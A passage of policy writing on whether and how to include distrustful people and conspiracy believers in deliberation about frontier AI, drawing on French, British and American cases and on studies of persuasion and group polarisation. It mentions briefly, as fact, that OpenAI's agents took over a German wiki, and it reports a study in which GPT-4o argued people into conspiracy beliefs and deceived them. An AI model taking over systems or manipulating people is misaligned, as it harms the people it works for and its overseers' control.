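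The convener would have to distinguish deception from error and silence. OpenAI withheld information from the public when it kept quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, but that isn't the same as lying to a panel. If a panel had asked during those weeks whether the company's agents had got out of its control, and its staff had said no, that would have been deception. Participants should therefore have to correct a false statement within a few days of discovering it, and face a penalty if they knowingly leave it uncorrected.

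Rawls gives a reason to hold officials to a higher standard than ordinary citizens. He thinks judges, legislators and ministers have a duty to explain fundamental decisions with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept, and that people exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe those reasons are sufficient. An official who gives a panel a cover story fails in that duty. The duty doesn't apply to discussion in churches, universities or newspapers, so a citizen can share a wild suspicion with friends without violating it. Rawls calls the duty moral rather than legal, because a legal duty would conflict with free speech. But a convener can still make honesty a condition of taking part, and would then have to remove an official who had joined under a false name, a tactic Sunstein and Vermeule suggested.

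Neither companies nor their critics should be excluded from frontier AI policy for their beliefs. An executive who suspects that rivals secretly fund a campaign group should still be allowed to take part, and so should a campaigner who thinks the executive is hiding something.

### When a group accuses the lab that is consulting it

Suppose a lab invites 20 organisations to discuss the conditions for releasing its next model. Another group, with 3,000 members, applies to join. It says the lab already has a more dangerous model and is hiding it. Its evidence is an anonymous message, apparently from an employee, and a large purchase of computing power that the lab has never explained. One member once sent a threatening email to an engineer, and the group then expelled him and told the police.

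| Response | Reason for it | Reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| A seat | The group can question the lab and influence the recommendations | It would help to judge its own accusation |
| A written submission | It costs little and puts the evidence on record | The lab could ignore it, or try to identify the source |
| Testimony as a witness | Both sides can question the evidence | The group has no say in the recommendations |
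| An independent convener | The lab no longer judges an accusation against itself | It takes time, and the lab loses control |
| Refusal | It protects staff and keeps to the agenda | If the accusation is true, refusal helps to hide the model |

Neither the threatening email nor the theory justifies refusal. The group dealt with the email properly, and if the hidden model exists, the discussion about releasing the safer one leaves out the most important fact.

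The group should submit its evidence in writing straight away, but to someone outside the lab, since the anonymous source may work there. An independent convener should then appoint an evaluator with access to the lab's computing records, because twenty organisations can't find out whether a model exists by discussing it. Once the evaluator has reported, the group and the lab's staff should both appear as witnesses and answer questions on equal terms.

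Whether the group gets a seat is a separate decision. If other campaign groups have seats, this one should qualify on the same criteria, such as its knowledge or the number of people it represents. It could help set the release conditions, but neither it nor the lab should vote on whether the group's accusation is true. Popa and Blok warn against "over-inclusion", in which an organiser includes conspiracists but ignores how deeply they distrust the organiser. Giving the group a seat without investigating its accusation would be an example of this.

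Refusal would be justified if the group's leaders had threatened the engineer themselves, had knowingly forged the message, or would not accept rules that bound everyone else. The independent convener should make that decision and give its reasons in writing. It should still consider any genuine evidence the group sends, because a document can be authentic whoever delivers it.

If a thorough search finds nothing, members of the group can still believe the hidden model exists and take part in discussing the release conditions, but the chair need not hear the accusation again without new evidence. If the evaluator finds the model, the consultation should stop until the lab explains itself, and the lab should not help run whatever replaces it.

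## What happens when deeply distrustful people take part

Organisers of public debates on vaccines, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops have already dealt with people who distrusted them or thought the result was fixed. How those people behaved depended a good deal on how they came to be there. A person chosen by lottery comes alone and sits with strangers, while an organised group has members, a strategy and a reputation to protect, and may gain more by stopping a debate than by joining it.

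### How many would a lottery seat?

Members of a citizens' assembly do much of their talking at small tables, so it matters how many distrustful people sit at each one. If 10 per cent of the population holds some belief and the organisers fill tables of eight at random, about 57 per cent of tables will have at least one believer (1 − 0.9⁸). Believers will hold a majority of five or more seats at only 0.04 per cent of tables, or about one in 2,300. Two-thirds of the tables with any believers will have exactly one, and that person is more likely to keep quiet than to dominate the discussion.

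The result is different for more common attitudes. Change Research put 36 per cent of American voters in a group that distrusts every institution. At that level, 97 per cent of tables would have at least one such person and 12 per cent would have a majority. A panel of 40, split into five tables, would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one table with a distrustful majority. An organiser can limit the effect by moving people between tables after each session.

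These figures apply if distrustful people are as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation. The table also gives figures for when they are only a third as likely.

| Share of population | Willingness to take part | Share of volunteers | Tables with at least one | Tables with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Same as others | 10% | 57% | 0.04% |
| 10% | A third of others' | 3.6% | 25% | 0.0003% |
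| 36% | Same as others | 36% | 97% | 12% |
| 36% | A third of others' | 16% | 75% | 0.4% |

Because distrustful people tend to refuse to take part, there is almost no danger that they will dominate a table, but many tables will include no distrustful people at all. Quotas for age or education don't correct this.

Nobody knows whether "a third" is the right figure for people who suspect AI labs. In Belgium, some people who had declined an invitation told Jacquet that they felt alienated from politics or thought the assembly would change nothing. *The "recognition," "belief," and "action" regarding conspiracy theories* (2025) cites research linking conspiracy beliefs to political apathy and low trust in government, which suggests that believers would often decline too. But Michael Neblo and colleagues found in 2010 that the Americans most willing to deliberate were often those put off by ordinary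 party politics. Their participants were to meet members of Congress. People tired of parties may welcome such an alternative, but they have no reason to come if they think it is rigged. An organiser could learn more by asking a sample of non-responders how much they trust the convener.

### A panel that counted its doubters

France tried something close to this in January 2021. At the prime minister's request, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly of unions, employers and associations, set up a panel of 35 people chosen by lottery to follow the Covid-19 vaccination campaign. Distrust was widespread. According to *The social specificities of hostility toward vaccination against Covid-19 in France*, surveys in late 2020 found that only 44 per cent of French people were willing to be vaccinated, compared with 81 per cent in the United Kingdom.

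CESE's *Vaccination : installation du collectif citoyen* (2021) lists the usual criteria for the citizens' panel lottery, such as age, occupation and type of town. *Vaccination Covid, le conseil citoyen commence ses travaux le 16 janvier* (2021), in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that the council also asked those selected to rate their intention to be vaccinated from 1 to 5. The council used this question about belief to compare the panel's balance of opinion with the country's and to make sure that doubters were included. The result was 17 per cent hostile, 45 per cent undecided and 38 per cent in favour, or about six, sixteen and thirteen people. The panel was slightly less keen on the vaccine than the public was.

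The panel met online for seven sessions of two and a half days. Its questions came from the health minister and the council advising the government on vaccination. Several took the campaign for granted and were about how to win people's trust or persuade the hesitant. A hostile member could do little with such a question except object to it.

The members still gave advice that a group of enthusiasts might not have thought of. In CESE's *Collectif citoyen sur la vaccination* (2021), which compiles their recommendations, they said they felt deceived because AstraZeneca's vaccine had changed its name during a controversy but not its composition. They wanted a scientist independent of the government to speak beside ministers and admit uncertainty about side effects. They also suggested giving a platform to people who disliked the government's handling of the epidemic but favoured vaccination,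 such as a nurse who had spoken to them.

In July the panel discussed whether to make vaccination compulsory. Some members said they were thinking of getting vaccinated but that compulsion might put them off, so hesitant people were still speaking up after six months. The panel disagreed about compulsion for health workers, but a majority thought any such rule should apply to everyone or to nobody. Two days after the session ended, President Macron announced compulsory vaccination for health workers only.

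CESE's *Session bilan du collectif citoyen vaccination* (2021) reports that the prime minister said in September that the government had carried out many of the panel's recommendations, particularly on communication and on taking vaccines to people who had trouble getting them. He was judging his own government, but even by his account the panel's advice had most effect on how the government ran the campaign. *France's citizen consultation on vaccination and the challenges of participatory democracy* (Ward, Cafiero and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier French consultation, held in 2016, as a missed opportunity to find out whether people would accept vaccine mandates.

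The panel shows that a group can do useful work even when most of its members are hostile or undecided. We can't tell whether the hostile members changed their minds, because they gave their ratings anonymously and the panel made its recommendations collectively. People can also be hostile to a vaccine without believing a conspiracy theory, though some of the six may have believed one.

The case resembles AI in that the government both convened the panel and ran the campaign that people distrusted. But members could refuse the vaccine without much consequence until July, while people who distrust a frontier model can't opt out of the risk that someone else will misuse it. A lab could still copy the council's method by asking everyone selected in its lottery how much they trust the company to tell the truth about its models.

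### Opponents who stopped the debate

France's national debate on nanotechnology went much worse. Seven ministries asked the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP), an independent agency, to organise it, and the commission planned 17 public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. The main opponents were Pièces et main d'œuvre, a small activist group from Grenoble. *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference* (Bensaude-Vincent, 2021) recounts that the group had been attacking Minatec, a large research complex in the city, since 2004. Public bodies had put 193 million euros into building it without first holding a debate. The activists concluded that the national debate was meant to win acceptance for decisions officials had already made.

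Some protesters set out to stop France's public debate on nanotechnology. According to CosmeticsDesign's *France’s public nano-debate suffers from continued protests* (2010), they whistled and shouted to prevent others from taking part. The commission running the debate responded by moving the speakers to another room, broadcasting the discussion and taking questions online, which critics called a debate without a public. In Marseille, the organisers refused entry to people they said had helped disrupt the Lyon meeting. Pièces et main d'œuvre complained that the organisers also had members of the public sign a promise not to cause disruption.

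Accounts differ on how badly protesters disrupted the nanotechnology debate. Bensaude-Vincent reports cancellations in five cities and systematic disruption after one or two peaceful meetings, while Chemistry World's *Protestors have caused the public to be banned from nanotechnology debates* counted nine successful meetings before the debate was over. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported a total attendance of 3,216; the organisers had hoped for 10,000 to 15,000.

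A government reply in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, blamed a few troublemakers and called the disruption a denial of democracy, which is a fair description of shouting down a public meeting. But the organisers later conceded much of what the protesters had complained about. The CNDP's president wrote in its *Rapport d’activité 2009 ⁄ 2010* (2010) that the authorities had already made some decisions, including the creation of Minatec and a national investment plan, so the question of whether to develop nanotechnology seemed out of date or already settled. He thought such a debate should take place while other options were still possible.

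The activists were therefore right that the debate came too late, and the timing was public knowledge. A belief test that excluded them for saying so would have excluded people for being correct. The rules in Marseille dealt with conduct rather than beliefs, and people who had stopped others from speaking had little ground for complaint. But the organisers decided who had disrupted the event in Lyon, and anyone they wrongly identified would have needed an independent person to appeal to.

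The disruption doesn't seem to have won the opponents much. In its answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 79816*, the government said the debate had shown that people wanted information, transparency and continuing dialogue. Bensaude-Vincent writes that the government then took two years to announce two modest measures, a website for information and another for dialogue, and implemented neither. In 2013 activists disrupted the first of a series of public meetings on synthetic biology, which gave the authorities an excuse to cancel the rest.

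A different organiser had more success with the same opponents. In 2006 VivAgora, a civil society organisation, held six debates on nanotechnology in Grenoble with a local science centre. The debates were fairly peaceful, although Pièces et main d'œuvre campaigned against them. Bensaude-Vincent became VivAgora's president the following year, so she is not a neutral judge of its work. Public agencies provided most of VivAgora's money, so it was not entirely independent of the state. Still, the comparison suggests that opponents may let a debate go ahead when a ministry isn't running it.

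This case is the closest of these to AI in its timing. A lab that asks the public about the conditions for releasing a model after spending a fortune on training it is in much the same position as the French ministries. However, a lab can hold its consultation online and by invitation, which makes disruption easier to prevent and critics easier to ignore. Anyone could also look up the decisions the activists objected to, whereas people who suspect a lab of hiding a model can't check.

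### Open meetings and recruited groups

Britain's GM Nation debate on genetically modified crops, held over six weeks in the summer of 2003, allows a comparison between people who chose to come and people the organisers recruited. An independent board whose members held a wide range of views on the subject oversaw the debate. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, describes both methods. Anyone could attend the open meetings, and about 20,000 people did. The Open University cites estimates of between 400 and 700 meetings, many of them run by local groups. The organisers also recruited 77 people to reflect the make-up of the population and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings the members looked into the subject and kept diaries.

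Participants and visitors to the debate's website returned more than 36,000 questionnaires. According to GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, 54 per cent of respondents said that Britain should never grow them and only 2 per cent found them acceptable in any circumstances. The evaluators also put the debate's questions to a representative sample. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that 36 per cent of this sample opposed GM food, 13 per cent favoured it and about two in five did neither. The two sets of percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the first is about growing GM crops and the second about GM food, but Rowe and colleagues concluded that participants were more negative than the public.

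The recruited groups also became more sceptical as they learned more, so the scepticism at the open meetings was not proof that activists had packed them. GMWatch reports this change from the official findings, and *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*, in Times Higher Education, reports the same pattern. Seventy-seven people are too few to settle the matter, and different reading materials might have influenced them differently. Even so, the open meetings probably exaggerated a doubt that other people would have come to share if they had studied the subject.

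Neither method had much influence. Rowe and colleagues found that the government later based its policy on other concerns, with no clear input from the debate. Participants had suspected this would happen, so the outcome confirmed their distrust.

GM Nation took place when British farmers were not yet growing GM crops commercially, so the government still had a real choice. Frontier AI is already in wide use, though a lab could consult before training a particular model. The lesson about recruitment applies more easily to AI. If a lab or ministry holds an open meeting on AI, people with strong opinions will fill it, and the organiser will need a recruited group to find out how far others agree. The organiser should not use that group as a reason to ignore what people said at the open meeting.

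### Chemtrails and geoengineering

The woman who thinks the labs and the government are hiding what models can do has more in common with believers in "chemtrails" than with opponents of GM food. Chemtrail believers think the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that governments are secretly spraying. There is no good evidence for this. But scientists do study solar geoengineering, which could involve spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth, so the false claim resembles something some researchers have proposed. Suspicion of AI labs has a similar basis in fact, since labs do have unreleased models.

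This resemblance makes it hard to discuss one without the other. *Science on YouTube* (2016) found that searches for "geoengineering" led largely to videos that challenged mainstream climate science or promoted conspiracy theories, and that none of the videos in its sample rebutted the chemtrail theory. A website for chemtrail believers had advised them to use the scientific term because "chemtrails" led people to pages about hoaxes. A convener who screened AI volunteers by their vocabulary would have the same problem, because someone who would be rejected for writing "cover-up" could get in by learning to write "undisclosed capabilities" instead.

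In *Conspiracy theories as engines of connection for enriched public debates*, the anthropologist Dorthe (2025) draws on fieldwork in four countries among people who hold conspiracy theories about geoengineering and Covid-19 vaccines. Since 2015 he has attended their gatherings, interviewed them and followed their websites. He finds that the two sets of theories reinforce each other, and that the distrust is mutual, because people who make science policy also distrust those they regard as conspiracists. The fieldwork can show how believers connect facts with fears and political values, but not how they would behave on a panel with people who disagree, since nobody assigned them to one.

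People who believe in chemtrails have remained active in politics despite being left out of scientific discussions. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releasing substances into the air to change the weather or climate, and chemtrails came up repeatedly in the arguments over these laws. Something similar could happen with AI. If a lab refuses to hear someone's complaint, that person can still write to a legislator, who may know less than the lab about which part of it is true.

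### Can a conversation change a believer's mind?

Deliberating with conspiracists would have little point if, as many people assume, they can't learn from evidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this assumption on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to argue against it, while a control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations had three rounds and averaged about eight minutes.

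Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 per cent. In the first study, it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27 per cent of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the controls. The effect was still there two months later. It was smaller among people who had little trust in institutions or in AI, and among those whose theory was central to how they saw the world, but it didn't disappear in any of these groups.

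This is strong evidence that many believers respond to arguments that address their own reasons. But most of those who became less certain still thought their theory was more likely true than false. They were also talking in private, where they could concede a point without embarrassment in front of strangers. And the model could draw on a large public record about subjects such as the 2020 election. If someone asks it whether OpenAI has a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has seen, it has little evidence beyond what OpenAI has published, and the person may reasonably object that OpenAI built the model that is answering.

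A follow-up study found that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a theory and told another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to argue for or against it. In the first of three experiments, they used a version without its safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The standard version, with its safeguards, had almost the same effects. Participants also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it.

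Costello and colleagues found two partial remedies. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to slightly below its starting level. However, these participants also learned that the model had deceived them, and a panel member might never find that out.

A convener should be careful about using a model to brief or persuade participants. If people believe a claim less after talking to a model, the model was persuasive, but the claim may still be true. In August 2026, for example, a model could probably have talked someone out of the correct suspicion that OpenAI was concealing an incident. If a panel does use a model, members should be able to read its instructions and check its claims, and the lab they are discussing should not choose the model.

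### Do groups become more extreme?

Sunstein's claim that like-minded people become more extreme as they talk has some experimental support. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie recruited residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Small groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberal groups were more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less with one another.

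Deliberative polls, which assign people to groups at random and give each group a moderator, have produced a more reassuring result. In 2022, Robert Luskin and colleagues, including the method's inventor, James Fishkin, examined 21 of these polls. They compared each group's opinions on each issue before and after discussion, 2,601 comparisons in all, and found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme. If anything, opinions moved slightly towards the middle.

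The difference might be due to the mix of people or to the rules. A Finnish experiment on immigration, published by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä in 2015, helps to separate the two. They put some participants in groups with mixed views and others in like-minded groups, and all the groups had facilitators and rules for discussion. People who opposed immigration became more tolerant even in groups where everyone had opposed it at the start.

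This matters for the 12 per cent of tables that would have a distrustful majority in the earlier example. The Colorado result suggests that people at such a table could make each other more suspicious, and the Finnish result suggests that a good facilitator and a shared briefing may prevent this. But these studies dealt with ordinary political disagreements, and participants had no particular reason to distrust the facilitator. Someone who believes that a lab has rigged the event might see the facilitator's efforts to keep order as further evidence of rigging.

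### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have tested what happens when conspiracists take part in deliberation on AI. Some participants in the Snohomish County assembly and in Meta's forums probably believed a conspiracy theory about technology companies, but the published results don't distinguish them from the other participants.

In a good experiment, researchers would first survey a large sample and record how many believers and others accept an invitation to take part. They would then seat two believers at each of 64 tables of eight and none at another 64. The remaining believers would answer the same surveys without taking part. With 1,024 people at the tables, fewer than took part in Meta's 2023 forum, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two kinds of table. Researchers could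 also tell half the tables of each kind that a lab had convened them and the other half that a university had, provided that what they told each table was true.

| What to measure | Result in favour of inclusion | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | Members get better at telling true accusations from false ones | False accusations spread around the table |
| Questions to witnesses | More questions about missing evidence | Repeated questions that witnesses have already answered |
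| Speaking time | Everyone still gets a turn | Others fall silent or leave |
| Recommendations | Independent readers rate them as more thorough | The table can't agree on any |
| Trust among outsiders | Distrustful people who stayed at home find the result more credible | They dismiss it as before |

If researchers measured accuracy only by how far belief in conspiracy theories fell, a table whose members came to trust everything a lab told them would look like a success. Researchers should ask about several accusations they already know to be true or false, including some that turned out to be true, such as the claim that OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' takeover of the German wiki. They couldn't include the claim that the labs and the government have agreed to hide what the labs' models can do, because they wouldn't know the right answer.
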